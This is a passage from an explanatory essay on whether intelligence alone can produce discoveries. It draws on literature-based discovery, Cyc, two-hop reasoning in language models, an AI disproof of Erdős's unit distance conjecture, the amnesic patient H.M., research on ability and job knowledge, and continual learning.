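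The method's best result also doesn't show how often it works. Smith and colleagues mention another team that used a knowledge graph to identify 41 approved drugs as possible treatments for COVID-19. Of these, steroids showed some benefit and hydroxychloroquine generally did not. As far as Smith and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had tested the others against the disease in a randomised trial.

### Half a trillion pairs

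Suppose that the scientific literature contained just a million findings. The number of possible pairs would be

1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion.

A reader who spent one second on each pair of findings from a collection of one million, and never slept, would need about 15,800 years. The kind of speeded-up mind that Vinge and Bostrom imagined would finish in about six days if it ran a million times faster than the reader. But some discoveries require connecting three findings. A million findings make about 170 quadrillion sets of three, which would take the same fast mind about 5,300 years to check.

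The six days would allow only a glance at each pair. If one pair in a million points to something true and useful, there are 500,000 good pairs. If the fast mind recognises all of them but also wrongly approves one in a thousand of the other pairs, it would produce about 500 million bad suggestions, and only about one suggestion in a thousand would be worth a trial. A faster mind with the same judgement would produce the same list sooner. Improving the list would require a better way to tell which pairs matter.

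Requiring a shared middle term, as Swanson did, rules out most pairs but leaves a great many. His program ARROWSMITH compared the titles of two sets of articles and listed the words found in both, leaving out about 5,000 words that are too common or vague to help. A person then had to decide which of the remaining words were meaningful. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that this takes "a high level of subject expertise".

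*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* shows how hard it is to automate that decision. Its software ranked everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's by the number of shared links, and fish oil came 1,025th. On the list for migraine, magnesium came 166th. A more refined statistical measure ranked them lower, at 1,512th and 458th. The rankings weren't necessarily bad, since some of the items above them may be good ideas that nobody has tried. But a medical researcher working down the first Raynaud's list would have had to test 1,024 other things before reaching fish oil. According to the same paper, Swanson did not begin with only the disease and an open list of candidates.

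Language models may be better judges. For *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, researchers asked GPT-4 for new combinations of drugs that might work together against breast cancer, then tested its suggestions in the laboratory. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, reports that three of the first 12 combinations did better than combinations already known to work, and that three of four in a second round also showed a joint effect. Those odds are far better than one in a thousand, although many treatments that succeed in the laboratory fail in patients. Testing is still the bottleneck. Freeman, Millikin and colleagues (2025) observe in *SKiM-GPT* that automated methods can produce many more hypotheses than anyone can easily test, and *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models* adds that many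 of them are false.

### Cyc and the price of common sense

Swanson relied on people to judge the connections. Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, wanted a machine that knew enough to judge them itself. In 1984 he started Cyc, the largest attempt so far to get intelligence from hand-entered facts and inference rules. According to Liu's *Cyc*, the project took 40 years and 2,000 person-years of work, produced 30 million rules and cost $200 million, which works out to about $7 a rule.

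Lenat had earlier written programs that made discoveries, some in mathematics, by following rules of thumb. They started well but soon ran "out of steam", as Liu's essay puts it, once they had exhausted his rules. He concluded that a machine needs a broad base of common sense before it can go on discovering things. Lenat (1995) gives examples of the facts his staff typed in: nobody eats while asleep; noses are usually visible, but hearts are not; half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave out such facts because every reader knows them.

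Logic can derive many facts from a few entries. Suppose Cyc holds a family tree of 10,000 groups of animals and plants. Recording separately that no mouse is a moose, no moose is a mushroom and so on would take nearly 50 million statements. One rule can replace them: two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. The difficulty is finding the few inferences relevant to a question. Cyc had tens of millions of statements to choose from, and arguments could run to hundreds of steps, so its search involved the same explosion of possibilities as a chess program's.

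Lenat expected people to type in knowledge only until Cyc had enough to learn by reading and even carry out scientific experiments, according to Liu, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). In 1986 Lenat thought this would take at least 250,000 rules, and probably twice as many. Cyc ended up with 60 times the higher figure, but the breakthrough he kept predicting never came.

Cyc did have some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project in which the company Lucid used Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was meant to explain, step by step, why it had picked each one. But the company first had to add new medical information to Cyc, because its common-sense knowledge was not enough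 for this task.

People disagree about why Cyc failed. Liu partly blames the secrecy and insularity of Cycorp, Lenat's company, which left outsiders with no evidence that the system had any general intelligence. Another possible cause is Cyc's reliance on logic. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" and notes that it used logic in more or less the form that Aristotle and Leibniz had. Logic works best with statements that are simply true or false, while much of everyday knowledge concerns what usually happens or what resembles what. A third explanation is that Cyc hardly learned. Each time it lacked a fact, a person had to notice the gap and fill it. It is hard to believe that Cyc was still short of the point at which learning would take off, as a defender could argue, because it had already overshot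 the estimate 60 times over.

Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, defends Lenat's aim rather than the result. He writes that getting machines to represent common sense and reason with it "still must be done", whatever one thinks of Lenat's approach. Since there was only one Cyc, and it combined hand-entered facts, strict logic and secrecy from the start, we can't tell from its history which of these caused its problems. Language models later picked up a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, which shows that it doesn't have to be entered by hand. But they also do without Cyc's strict logic, so their success doesn't settle the question either.

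### Two facts in the same language model

A language model that has learned two facts may still fail to connect them. For example, finding the year the author of *Frankenstein* was born takes two steps, or hops, from the book to Mary Shelley and from Mary Shelley to 1797. A model that writes out its reasoning can write her name first and then answer an easy question about her. Researchers test whether a model can make the connection internally by having it answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

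Models are surprisingly bad at connecting facts they already know. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models failed two-hop questions even though they answered both single-hop questions correctly. Researchers call this the compositionality gap. When they looked inside the models, they found that the early layers often retrieved the middle item, here Mary Shelley, but the later layers did not use it.

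Making a model larger helps only a little. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, or pieces of words. The models scored at least 99.1% when asked for a person's birth year that they could find in one step. If two steps were as reliable as one, they should score at least 98% on questions that led through a second person. On those questions, only the largest transformers, the standard type of model, reached about 50%, and most others scored close to chance. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the largest models' advantage. The leading commercial models are much larger, so they may well do better.

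Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, traced part of the difficulty to how language models learn. They made up facts and tested models on two-hop questions whose middle item had never occurred in a two-hop example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. They then designed a model that runs through its layers twice and passes the middle item from the first run to the second as if it were a word. When they trained it only to give answers, two of its three versions were almost perfect. But real language models are trained to predict every word of a text. When they trained their model that way, its accuracy rose and then fell. It could still recall both facts, but it got worse at the second hop.

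Other results also suggest that the ability to connect facts depends on training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) attributes the limit on this ability, as its title states, to what a model is exposed to during its initial training. It cites a 2025 conference paper which concluded that models can learn to reason this way, "but only if they have lots of training data". For *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), researchers trained a model specifically to reason internally. On two-hop questions, it did about as well as a model that wrote out its reasoning. It also beat other methods that don't use written reasoning, by more than 20% on one set of questions and by 7% on another.

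So a machine can store both facts, run at full speed and still miss what follows from them. Current models can reduce this problem by writing down their reasoning, but they still need a starting point. Either someone has to ask about fish oil and Raynaud's, or the model has to try a great many directions until it finds a useful one.

### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026, an AI model did the latter and solved a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI (2026) had given an internal model a collection of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of them, from 1946, is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. If you put the points in a row, one unit apart, you get n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, and each pair involves two points.

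A finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column. They are also one unit apart when they are three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge now has 12 partners instead of four, so the grid gives about 6n pairs. With more points, still finer spacings can give each point more partners. Erdős showed that the number of pairs then grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the number is always at most n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n grows.

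The model disproved Erdős's conjecture by finding arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, for infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014, so doubling the number of points multiplies the number of pairs by 2^1.014, or about 2.02. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* explains that the gain is only about 1% per doubling, but that the conjecture ruled out virtually any such gain.

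Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a simpler version. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain where the proof's ideas came from. Number theorists can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers. If i is the square root of −1, the point a steps across and b steps up corresponds to the number a + bi, and such numbers have their own primes and factorisations. Number theorists know many richer systems of this kind, called number fields. Each has a degree, which is the number of ordinary coordinates needed to describe one of its numbers. The degree is 2 for Erdős's grid, and the new proof uses a sequence of fields whose degree grows without limit. The numbers in such a field form a grid in a space of many dimensions, and the proof flattens part of that grid onto the plane.

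For this to work, the fields must not become too unwieldy as their degree grows, or the grid points will lie too far apart. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of fields that stay manageable. Certain ordinary primes must also split into as many factors as possible in every field of the tower, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to arrange that. The last step resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The factors combine in an enormous number of ways, but the combinations fall into far fewer classes, so many must share a class. Comparing combinations in the same class yields many numbers that are exactly one unit from zero. These numbers serve the same purpose as the 12 partners in the finer grid.

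The model put these together in a new way. Erdős had used more and more primes with one number field, while the model kept the primes and used more and more fields. Sawin says people had missed this because replacing Erdős's field with any other single field gives his old result again, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" and made no progress.

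Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says that to find the solution, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, persist with number fields and know the relevant area of number theory. Few people, if any, met all four conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the nine already had the necessary knowledge and ability and could have found the counterexample themselves if somebody had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a reason to.

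Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard such a connection is to find. Imagine the shortest series of hints that would let an expert complete the proof, written as k binary digits. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2^k possible series, so a rough measure of difficulty is

2^k + t,

where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the right hints. Ten digits mean about a thousand series to try, and 30 mean about a billion. Speed can therefore make up for missing hints, but every extra digit doubles the work. Gowers's first hint for this problem is "Look for a counterexample", which takes only one digit, though most experts would have chosen the other value. His second is to generalise the best known construction. He guesses that the whole series is fairly short, because so many of the ideas were already in print. He did not expect AI to remain limited to proofs of this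 kind.

The model's record of its reasoning is consistent with a search through hints. Arul Shankar, who read it, reports that the model spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture and went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics. When it reached the crucial one, it worked out the proof methodically. Mathematicians could check the argument by reading it, so it did not need a trial as baricitinib did. Wood warns that one success does not show how often AI systems have offered proofs that turned out to be wrong, but those failures do not make this proof less valid.

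This example makes about the strongest case for connecting known facts, but the model still depended heavily on other people. Erdős posed the problem, and the model had learned its number theory from published human work. Victor Wang, also one of the nine, thinks its reasoning probably drew on two papers about towers of number fields, one by Hajir and Maire (2001) and one by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna (2021). The paper by Ellenberg and Venkatesh dates from 2007, so a model trained only on mathematics published by 2000 would have had none of these three papers.

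## How learning turns ability into performance

Brain surgery has come closer than any laboratory experiment to removing an intelligent person's ability to learn. On 1 September 1953, the American surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes of a 27-year-old man known in the literature as H.M. Epilepsy had left H.M. unable to work, and he and his family agreed to an operation that Scoville considered frankly experimental. His seizures became less disabling, but he could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom, and he seemed to forget each day's events as they happened.

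*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) described H.M. and nine other patients, most of whom had similar surgery for severe mental illness. When the psychologist Brenda Milner tested H.M. in April 1955, his IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, perhaps because he was less drowsy. A long series of tests revealed no weakness in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But his memory quotient, which has an average of 100 as IQ does, was only 67. When the memory test required him to learn pairs of words, he scored zero for the harder pairs and did not improve with practice.

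He gave the date as March 1953. Ten months after his family moved to another house on the same street, he still hadn't learned the new address, although he remembered the old one perfectly. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting any better, and reread the same magazines without finding them familiar. Half an hour after lunch, he could not remember having eaten.

D.C., a 47-year-old doctor with paranoid schizophrenia, had the same kind of memory loss after a similar operation. His IQ was 122 and his memory quotient 70. He told Milner that the hospital was unfamiliar because he had arrived only the night before, but he had been there for six weeks. She told him her name repeatedly, and each time he took it as new. He drew a dog and an elephant at her request, and half an hour later he did not recognise the drawings as his own.

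Another patient, I.S., had the same IQ as D.C., but her surgeon removed less tissue and spared the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Her memory remained excellent.

| Patient | How far back the removal extended | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | 8 cm | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | 5.5 cm | 122 | 70 |
| M.R. | 5 cm | 123 | 81 |
| I.S. | 4 cm, sparing the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |

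Nobody could have told from their IQ scores alone which of these patients could still learn. One reason is that Milner used the Wechsler-Bellevue test, which, as Brown (2016) notes in *Hebb and Cattell*, was new in leaving out tests of memory. It measured what people already knew and what they could work out on the spot. H.M.'s scores on such tests stayed about the same for more than 40 years. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 at about 71.

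### What H.M. could still learn

H.M. and D.C. could reason about whatever was in front of them and use what they had learned long before. D.C. described his medical training in minute detail. Both could also hold a three-figure number in mind for several minutes, but they lost it as soon as they turned to something else. So they could solve a problem that fitted into one stretch of attention, but they could not pick up a longer one the next day where they had left off. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports a follow-up of H.M.'s case after 14 years, during which he spent some nights at a research centre. On three of them he rang for the nurse and asked, with many apologies, where he was and how he had come to be there.

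H.M. could still learn in some ways. Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror, which is awkward because the mirror reverses the image. Over three days he became faster and made fewer mistakes, although each day he didn't remember doing the task before. He still had the skill nearly a year later. *The scope of preserved procedural memory in amnesia* (Cavaco, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) reports that other people with amnesia could also learn practical skills, such as weaving on a small loom.

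Many neuroscientists concluded that a person can have a skill without knowing any facts about it. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, disagree, because H.M. had to be given the instructions again every time he sat down to trace the star. His hand movements had become more precise, but he did not know what to do with them until someone told him. In their view, a tennis player needs both precise movements and a growing knowledge of which shot to play, and H.M. could acquire only the precision. His inability to learn the Tower of Hanoi fits their view. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The movements are easy to make, but it is hard to know which ones to make.

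He also picked up a few facts. Thirteen years after his operation, he drew an accurate floor plan of a house he had first entered eight years earlier, presumably because he had walked through its rooms thousands of times. In *Puzzling Thoughts for H.M.*, Skotko and colleagues (2004) used crosswords, a hobby of his, to test whether he could learn facts from after 1953. He learned some of them when he could link them to older knowledge. For example, he could connect Jonas Salk, who developed the polio vaccine, with what he already knew about polio.

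H.M. is not a perfect example of intelligence without learning, because he could still learn a little and had 27 years of learning behind him, including language, arithmetic and a trade. If he had never been able to learn, he would not have understood the questions in the IQ test. His case shows what happens when adults lose most of the ability to learn but can still use what they already know. Like the hand-built knowledge base Cyc, he had a large stock of common sense and depended on other people to supply whatever was missing.

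### How ability becomes knowledge

Earlier brain operations had led psychologists to divide intelligence into two parts. In the late 1930s the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb tested patients who had lost parts of their frontal lobes, and was surprised at how well they did. One man's IQ rose from 83 to 94 after surgeons removed tissue from both lobes to treat his epilepsy. Hebb suspected that standard tests mostly measured habits of thought the patients had acquired before the damage. In 1941 he argued that a person may need intellectual power to find a better way of doing something, "but not necessarily for its persistence", as Brown quotes him.

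Raymond Cattell, a British-born psychologist working in the United States, heard Hebb's ideas that year. In 1943 he published a similar theory under the names psychologists still use. Fluid ability is the general ability to see relations between things, familiar or not. Cattell thought it increases until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". People need fluid ability to form these habits but can later use them without fresh insight. A child may have to reason that 7 × 8 is 7 × 7 plus another 7, while an adult remembers 56. Brown concludes from letters between the two men that Cattell took Hebb's two types of intelligence and renamed them.

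Cattell's later investment theory holds that people develop crystallized ability by investing their fluid ability, along with time and effort, in learning. *Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance* explains that crystallized ability is easy to measure in schoolchildren because most of their investment goes into the curriculum. Adults invest in different jobs and hobbies. A nurse and a mechanic who were equally good at school may each know thousands of things that the other does not, and a general vocabulary test will miss most of them.

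In these terms, H.M. kept his fluid ability and the crystallized ability he had acquired before 1953, but he could no longer use his fluid ability to acquire new crystallized ability.

Investment theory predicts that people with more fluid ability will gain more knowledge. *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* (2022) reports that several large studies of schoolchildren support this. However, *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) reports that among 341 German pupils tested twice, a year apart, fluid ability at the start did not significantly predict gains in crystallized ability. It did predict which pupils came to enjoy thinking more, and pupils who enjoyed thinking at the start gained more fluid ability. A year may be too short for differences in knowledge to show, particularly when pupils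 have similar lessons.

The influence may also run from knowledge to reasoning. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a test of reasoning with patterns. They tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. If V and M are a person's first scores in vocabulary and pattern reasoning, the changes by the second test are roughly

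ΔV = β₁V + γ₁M

ΔM = β₂M + γ₂V.

The β terms account for high scorers having less room to improve. The theories differ on the γ terms. Investment theory requires γ₁ to be positive, because reasoning helps people learn words, but it doesn't require γ₂. In a rival theory, mutualism, abilities help each other grow, so both γ terms should be positive. According to the theory that g causes all the scores, neither ability directly affects the other.

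The version with both links fitted the data best by a wide margin. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Testing the network theory of intelligence required this kind of evidence, which comes from following the same people over time. If the theory is right, learning adds to a person's later ability to reason, so it may be impossible even in principle to hold intelligence fixed while knowledge grows.

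But the changes were small. Average vocabulary rose by less than half a point, on a test where scores typically varied by about eight points from person to person. Measurement error could also have produced some of the pattern. Someone with a large vocabulary who does badly on the reasoning test may have had a bad day, and will tend to do better next time even if vocabulary contributes nothing to reasoning. An experiment that taught some people more words and then tested their reasoning would be more convincing.

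### Job knowledge

In *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986) combined four studies of 1,474 people in total, all in moderately complex jobs. Each person had taken a test of general mental ability, a test of job knowledge and a work sample test, in which they carried out part of the job while someone scored them. The data also included how long each person had been in the job and how supervisors rated them.

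They analysed the results with path analysis, a method for dividing a correlation among the routes that could have produced it. The researcher draws an arrow from each supposed cause to its effect and estimates the strength of each arrow from the data. The strength of an indirect route is the product of the strengths of its arrows. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in ability raises job knowledge by 0.5 standard deviations, and the same rise in job knowledge raises performance by 0.6 standard deviations. The indirect effect of ability on performance is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If ability also has a direct effect of 0.06, the total effect is 0.36, and five sixths of it passes through knowledge.

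Those numbers are invented, but the proportion is realistic. Schmidt and colleagues found that job knowledge had the strongest influence on how well people did on the work sample. In a later review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) put the direct effect of ability at about 20% of its indirect effect through job knowledge. For supervisors it was about 50%, so a third of the total effect was direct. Perhaps supervisors more often face problems that nobody has taught them to solve.

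Experience, like ability, improved performance mainly through learning. In jobs of medium complexity, performance rose steadily with experience for about five years and then levelled off. Among people with up to five years in the job, experience correlated with work sample scores at 0.47. Among people whose experience ranged from under six months to over 30 years, its correlation with performance was only 0.18. By contrast, Schmidt and Hunter report that mental ability continues to predict performance indefinitely.

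Other studies have also found that ability improves performance through knowledge. Ree, Carretta and Teachout studied 3,428 trainee pilots in *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*. Ability affected how much the trainees learned in the classroom, which in turn affected how well they flew in front of an examiner. In *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship*, 200 students ran a simulated truck-dispatching office. A written test of job knowledge predicted their success better than a test of mental ability did, and job knowledge accounted for the link between ability and success.

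However, path analysis can't show that the arrows point the right way. Schmidt and colleagues assumed that each arrow belonged in the model and estimated its strength. *The Role of Early Supervisory Experience in Supervisor Performance* tested their model on 570 soldiers and found that it fitted best with an added arrow from ability to experience, probably because the army gave soldiers who had already shown ability more chances to lead. Some of the apparent benefit of experience may therefore be due to ability, and ability may help partly because able people are given more chances to learn.

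Supervisors' ratings are also a questionable measure of performance. In the 1986 data, job knowledge affected ratings several times more strongly than work sample performance did. Supervisors may have been rating how knowledgeable people seemed rather than how well they did the work.

Psychologists have also had to lower their estimate of how well ability predicts job performance. For years the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, from a large body of American employment research. Researchers had corrected this figure upwards because employers don't hire the applicants who do worst, so the people studied differ less in ability than the applicants did, which lowers the correlation. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that many of these corrections were too large. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, published by SIOP, the main American society for psychologists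 who study work, quotes Sackett calling the result a "course correction".

The new correlation between mental ability and job performance is 0.31. Squaring the correlations shows that ability accounts for about 10% of the variance in performance, down from the earlier estimate of 26%, so a high test score predicts performance less well than personnel psychologists used to think. HumRRO, an American research organisation, ranks ability fifth among the best predictors, behind structured interviews (0.42), job knowledge tests (0.40), biographical questionnaires (0.38) and work samples (0.33). Employers can give job knowledge tests only to people who have already learned the job, and ability probably helped them learn it, so the ranking doesn't show that knowledge matters more than ability. The lower correlation also doesn't show how much of ability's effect passes through knowledge.

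### Able novices and less able experts

Ability and knowledge usually go together, so it is hard to tell which of them produces a result. A study can separate them by including people who have a lot of one and little of the other. Recht and Leslie did this in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (1988). They divided 64 American pupils aged about 13 into four equal groups, which were good readers who knew a lot about baseball, good readers who knew little, poor readers who knew a lot and poor readers who knew little. The pupils read an account of half an inning of a game, then acted it out with small figures on a model field, retold it in words and picked out its most important sentences.

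Poor readers who knew baseball did much better than good readers who did not. Among pupils with similar knowledge of the game, reading ability made no significant difference. A pupil who knows the rules can predict what may happen after a hit and recognise which details matter, while one who doesn't has to remember a series of unconnected events.

Schneider, Körkel and Weinert obtained a similar result with football in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance* (1989). They tested German children at three levels of school, some of whom knew a great deal about the game. These experts remembered more of a story about a match, drew more of the right inferences and noticed more contradictions. Experts with low scores on aptitude tests outperformed novices with high scores and did about as well as experts with high scores.

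Both experiments show that knowledge can outweigh a large difference in ability, but only on a task that uses that knowledge. The young football experts would probably not have had the same advantage with a story about chemistry. Understanding an account of a match is also easier than solving a new problem, so extra ability may have helped little once a child knew the game.

Ceci and Liker used a harder task in *A Day at the Races* (1986). They studied 30 men who had gone to horse races regularly for years and divided them into 14 experts and 16 non-experts by how well they could predict the betting odds at the start of a race. The two groups had about the same average IQ, close to 100. Each man then compared 50 pairs of horses, using information such as past speeds, jockeys and track conditions. The experts adjusted the importance of one piece of information according to several others.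 For instance, they gave a fast time more weight if the horse had achieved it on a slow track while running wide. The complexity of a man's reasoning had no detectable connection with his IQ, and experts with low IQs reasoned in more complex ways than non-experts with high ones.

Detterman and Spry criticised the study in *Is It Smart to Play the Horses?* (1988), in part because of its size. With only 14 experts, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant. Even with all 30 men, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about one time in three. So IQ could have mattered about as much at the racetrack as it does in ordinary jobs without Ceci and Liker detecting it. The experts were also good at predicting odds, which depend on how other people bet, and that is different from predicting winners. The study does show that men of average IQ can learn to reason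 in very complex ways about something they have studied for years.

Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, make a similar complaint about research on experts in general. The samples are often small and often include people who differ little in ability, which makes ability look less important than it is. Hambrick and his colleagues also point out that ability still predicts job performance among people with long experience.

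In *Effects of Domain Knowledge, Working Memory Capacity, and Age on Cognitive Performance* (2002), Hambrick and Engle had avoided both problems. They recruited 181 adults who varied widely in age, knowledge of baseball and working memory capacity, which is the ability to keep information in mind while using it and is closely related to fluid ability. The participants listened to simulated radio broadcasts of baseball games and answered questions about them. Knowledge of baseball had a strong effect, as in the earlier experiments, and it mattered more than working memory capacity. But people with more working memory capacity also remembered more, and this advantage was no smaller among those who knew the game well, so knowledge did not make up for differences in ability.

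### Intelligence and practice in chess players

Comparing experts with novices at one moment also doesn't show how quickly the novices improve, and a clever novice may not remain a novice for long. Chess is useful for studying this because ratings record players' skill over many years, and the number of tournament games they play roughly measures their practice.

In an early study, *Does Chess Need Intelligence?* (2007), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested 57 young players and found that practice had the most influence on skill. Among the best 23, the more intelligent children were, if anything, slightly weaker players, but they also practised less. Slow learners get into an elite group only if they practise a great deal, while quick learners can get there with less practice. Comparing players within the group can therefore hide the benefit of intelligence or even make it look like a disadvantage.

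*The Joint Influence of Intelligence and Practice on Skill Development Throughout the Life Span* (Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues, 2019) followed 90 Austrian chess players through their careers. Both intelligence and practice made people better at chess, and more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice. They improved faster, reached a higher peak and kept more of their skill in old age.

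Suppose two players start with equal ratings, and one gains 2 points from each tournament while the other gains 3. After 10 tournaments they are 10 points apart, and after 200 they are 200 points apart. All of that difference is due to the faster player's ability to learn, but none of it would exist if neither had played. So it makes little sense to ask how much of a player's skill comes from intelligence and how much from practice, as Vaci and colleagues also concluded. The slower player can still stay ahead by playing more than one and a half times as many tournaments, since 300 tournaments at 2 points each add as much as 200 at 3.

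This supports Kelly, because intelligence produces skill only through practice, which takes time. But it also supports Yudkowsky, because a more intelligent mind needs less practice to reach a given level, and no study of human beings shows how much less a mind far outside the human range would need. Chess programs can make up for learning little from each game by playing millions of games against themselves in a few days.

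### AI models after training

A language model's developer normally stops adjusting its weights before releasing it, so every conversation starts from the same weights. Critics often compare such a model to a person with amnesia, and the comparison with H.M. is closer than most. The model can reason and use what it learned before a certain date, but it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless another system stores it.

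A model can learn a good deal within a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues showed that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions. When they told it that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down very fast, it used the word correctly in a sentence.

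Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) describes a much harder test: translating English into Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The researchers included a Kalamang grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences in the model's instructions. The model then translated about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. It could use these hundreds of pages until the conversation ended, whereas H.M. forgot a three-digit number as soon as he turned to something else.

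Whether the model learned Kalamang from the grammar it was given depends on whether learning has to last. The person who studied the language still knew some of it the following week, but the model had to be given the whole grammar again and would be no quicker at using it the hundredth time than the first.

Developers get round this by letting models write notes that they can search and reread in later conversations. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's address or why an earlier repair failed, but less well for skills. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their mistakes, rather than because of their raw intellect. He compared training a model through written feedback to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one failed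 attempt and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. However good the notes become, no student gets to practise. H.M. had the opposite problem, since he kept the skill of tracing a star but didn't remember ever having tried it.

People who think fixed weights matter less can reply that employees could write down much of what they learn. A model that can read all of a company's records before it starts may not need the months a new employee needs to find out how things work. It also starts with far more knowledge. And a company can use the lessons from millions of conversations to train its next model, so lessons carry over from one model to the next even though each model's weights stay fixed. The strength of this reply depends on the job. Research on job knowledge suggests that most of the benefit of ability at work comes through knowledge, but the knowledge measured by a written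 test is easier to turn into notes than the judgement of an experienced racegoer.

The obvious remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the model works, which researchers call continual learning. The main obstacle is that a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so learning something new can damage what it learned before. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated this in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They trained a small network to add one to other numbers until it made no mistakes, then trained it only on adding two. Unlike a child, the network quickly lost the old sums as it learned the new ones.

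Mixing old examples with new ones greatly reduces the forgetting. But a large model has learned from trillions of words, and retraining on enough of them after every lesson would take a lot of computation. Training only a small set of additional weights protects more of the old knowledge but limits how much the model can change.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues tried another approach in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote notes on what followed from it and trained on those notes. Through trial and error, it learned to write notes that made this training more effective. It then answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. People also tend to remember more of what they have put into their own words. But when the model studied several passages in a row, it forgot much of what it had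 learned from the earlier ones.

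## What thinking cannot supply without observation

A language model that trains on its own notes about a passage can learn more of what the passage implies, but it can't learn facts unrelated to the passage. Kevin Kelly argues against thinkism on the grounds that the hardest problems depend on such facts. In a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium, he wrote that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and contemplating all the scientific literature, or get fusion working in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments. He also wrote that physicists who became 1,000 times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

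Kelly argued that the necessary data do not exist yet, and that producing them takes time because a cell's metabolism runs at the same rate however fast the scientist thinks. He expected people to simulate cells on computers one day and to run the simulations very fast, but thought they would still have to check the simulations against real cells, which are slow. He accepted that AI would speed up science, perhaps a great deal, and objected only to the idea of instant discoveries.

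More intelligence might reduce the data a discovery requires, and more laboratories might collect that data sooner. The limit Kelly describes on a fast mind therefore depends on how much data is needed and how quickly it can be collected, and he gave no figures for either.

### How many bits a discovery takes

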